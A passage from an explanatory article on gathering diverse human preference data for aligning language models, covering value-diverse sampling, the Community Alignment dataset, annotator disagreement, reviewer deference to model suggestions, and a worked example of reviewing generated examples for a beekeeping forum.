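$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}, \qquad r_1 - r_2 = a(f_1 - f_2) + b(w_1 - w_2)$$

When both answers are secular, $f_1 - f_2$ is zero and *a* disappears from the equation. Collecting more of these comparisons therefore makes the estimate of *b* more precise but provides no information about *a*.

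Zhang and colleagues first checked whether people's preferences are more varied than models' answers. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and for each one chose among a default Llama answer and three others. The researchers had selected those three to express opposing values or a balance between them. Most of the prompts concerned one of two dimensions of value, which run from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and from economic and physical security ("survival") to individual self-expression.

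People in every country varied widely on both dimensions. The researchers also had 21 models answer the same prompts freely. In English, almost all of the answers leaned secular and towards self-expression, and only 41% of people's preference scores fell within the area the models covered. People's scores probably look somewhat more spread out than they should, because each person answered only about seven prompts per dimension, so chance could shift their average a lot, but this can't explain why all 21 models leaned in the same direction.

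Sampling a model several times doesn't solve the problem, because each answer is drawn independently. If 4% of a model's answers express traditional values, the chance that a set of four contains at least one is 1 − 0.96⁴, or 15%. The researchers found an average of 15% across the models for traditional values and 30% for survival values.

Their remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They told one model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" in a single output, so it could make each answer different from those before it. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival answer rose from 30% to 53%, although the prompt mentioned neither kind of value.

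They then trained two Llama models to favor each kind of value, using prompts from PRISM. With independently sampled candidates, the fine-tuned models' answers beat the original model's only about half the time, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. With negatively correlated candidates from a single model, they won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the experiment shows that varied candidates make a preference learnable, but not that the trained models matched any group of people.

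The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a public collection of 233,319 comparisons made by a separate group of 3,603 paid annotators from the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44% of all comparisons include the annotator's explanation of their choice. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, enough to learn something about that person. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same candidates, so a developer can see how opinions on a single prompt differ.

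For someone writing demonstrations, the sampling method may be more useful than the data. It is an easy way to get a generator to produce views it would normally leave out. However, it doesn't control how common each view is, and 40% of the sets still had no traditional answer. Preferring a chatbot's answer is also different from holding the opinion in it. Someone who opposes a new tax may still want a chatbot to explain both sides, so the answer they choose wouldn't be a good demonstration of what they think.

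### Where human data goes wrong

Human data represents only the people who supplied it. SYNTHIA's filter removed Bluesky users with fewer than 100 posts, so its population is missing people who mostly read. Bluesky's users also aren't a cross-section of any country. Representative surveys avoid much of this problem but reach few members of small groups.

Some "human" data also comes from models. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, two sites where people take surveys for money, and recorded keystrokes and pasted text. They suspected that participants had used a language model for under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm individual cases, and some participants may only have polished their grammar. Still, a developer who pays a group's members for answers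 to avoid a model's stereotypes could receive answers that contain those stereotypes. Asking people not to use AI seemed to work on Prolific. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk worked less well because it made the answers worse.

Even a developer who has real answers from the right people must decide what to do when those people disagree. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated a model's answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity, using a five-point scale. About three people rated each answer, and they gave different ratings in 85% of cases. A 4 and a 5 count as different ratings, so much of the disagreement may be mild.

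The researchers then trained seven models to be less toxic, using five methods of handling the disagreement. The table shows the average change in toxicity, and more negative numbers mean larger reductions.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One rating per answer, without combining | −0.146 |
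| Only answers that everyone rated the same | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful information, but the methods also differed in how much data they kept. There were 5,475 ratings in total, while requiring full agreement would have left only about 260 of the 1,761 answers. That alone could explain why requiring full agreement did so badly.

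Averaging people's judgments worked nearly as well as keeping them all, but the goal here was to lower toxicity, and an average preserves how strongly people objected overall. This result doesn't show that averaging is safe for representing a group. When a community is divided, averaging its opinions can produce a middling answer that nobody gave, as in CultureLLM.

Models trained on women's ratings were slightly less toxic than those trained on men's, by 0.035. Agreement within each group was low, between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. One woman's ratings are therefore a poor substitute for ratings from many women, and one member's review of a community's demonstrations is presumably a poor substitute for review by many members.

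### Reviewing 100 generated examples

Reviewers may also adopt the generator's view. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label the themes in quotes from community conversations, some with a model's suggested labels and some without. The suggestions didn't save time, but people felt more confident with them and often adopted them, which changed the mix of labels. When the researchers used the assisted labels as an answer key, the model's measured performance rose. These were paid workers interpreting other people's words, and members of a group might defer less to a model when giving their own opinions. But having members answer a question before they see the generated answer takes little extra effort and avoids the risk.

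Suppose a developer wants to teach a student the views of a beekeeping forum. One question is whether to treat hives for varroa mites, a parasite that kills colonies. A generator has written 100 answers. A review could go like this:

1. **Survey the members.** The developer asks 400 randomly chosen members, leaving space for answers not on the list. Of these, 55% treat every hive on a schedule, 30% treat only when they count too many mites, and 15% never treat. The margin of error is about 5 percentage points.
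2. **Have reviewers answer first.** Twenty other members, also chosen at random, write their own answers before reading any generated ones. If 15% of the forum never treats, there is a 96% chance that at least one reviewer will say so.
3. **Get five judgments per example.** Each reviewer reads 25 examples and answers two questions about each: "Could a member have written this?" and "Do you agree with it?" The developer keeps all five votes and any comments.
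4. **Remove or rewrite.** An example goes if at least four of the five say that no member would write it. When the vote is closer, a member who holds the view rewrites the example.
5. **Add missing views and correct the proportions.** Members write the examples that the set lacks, and the developer removes surplus ones at random until the mix matches the survey.

The result might look like this:

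| View | Survey (%) | Generated | After rejections | Removed or added | Final set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat on a schedule | 55 | 82 | 72 | −17 | 55 |
| Treat when mite counts are high | 30 | 18 | 16 | +14 | 30 |
| Never treat | 15 | 0 | 0 | +15 | 15 |

Only about three of the 20 reviewers would hold the last view, and they shouldn't write all 15 examples of it, so the developer would need to find more members who never treat. These 29 new answers are also the most worth keeping if the developer later replaces the generated ones, because keeping human data slows the loss of variety over repeated rounds.

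The two questions in step 3 have to stay separate. Suppose the 100 examples had matched the survey from the start, and the developer kept only those that most reviewers agreed with. If a share *p* of members holds a view, the chance that at least three of five random reviewers agree with it is:

$$P(\text{keep}) = \sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

| View | Examples before the vote | Chance of keeping each | Expected number left | Share of what is left |
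|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat on a schedule | 55 | 59% | 32.6 | 86% |
| Treat when mite counts are high | 30 | 16% | 4.9 | 13% |
| Never treat | 15 | 3% | 0.4 | 1% |

Review by honest, randomly chosen members of the group would remove much of the variety of views from an accurate set of examples. Asking reviewers whether a member could have written each answer avoids this, provided they can recognize views that other members hold and they don't.

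The procedure doesn't check how views on different questions go together. Its 500 judgments, at two minutes each, also take about 17 hours. If an answer takes five minutes to write, members could write all 100 themselves in about 8 hours, so the generator doesn't save labor for a set this small.

Reviewing makes more sense when the 100 examples are a random sample from several thousand. The developer then has to use the members' findings to change the rest, for instance by telling the generator how many answers to write for each view and giving it members' own answers to work from. Reviewing a second sample would show whether the changes had worked.
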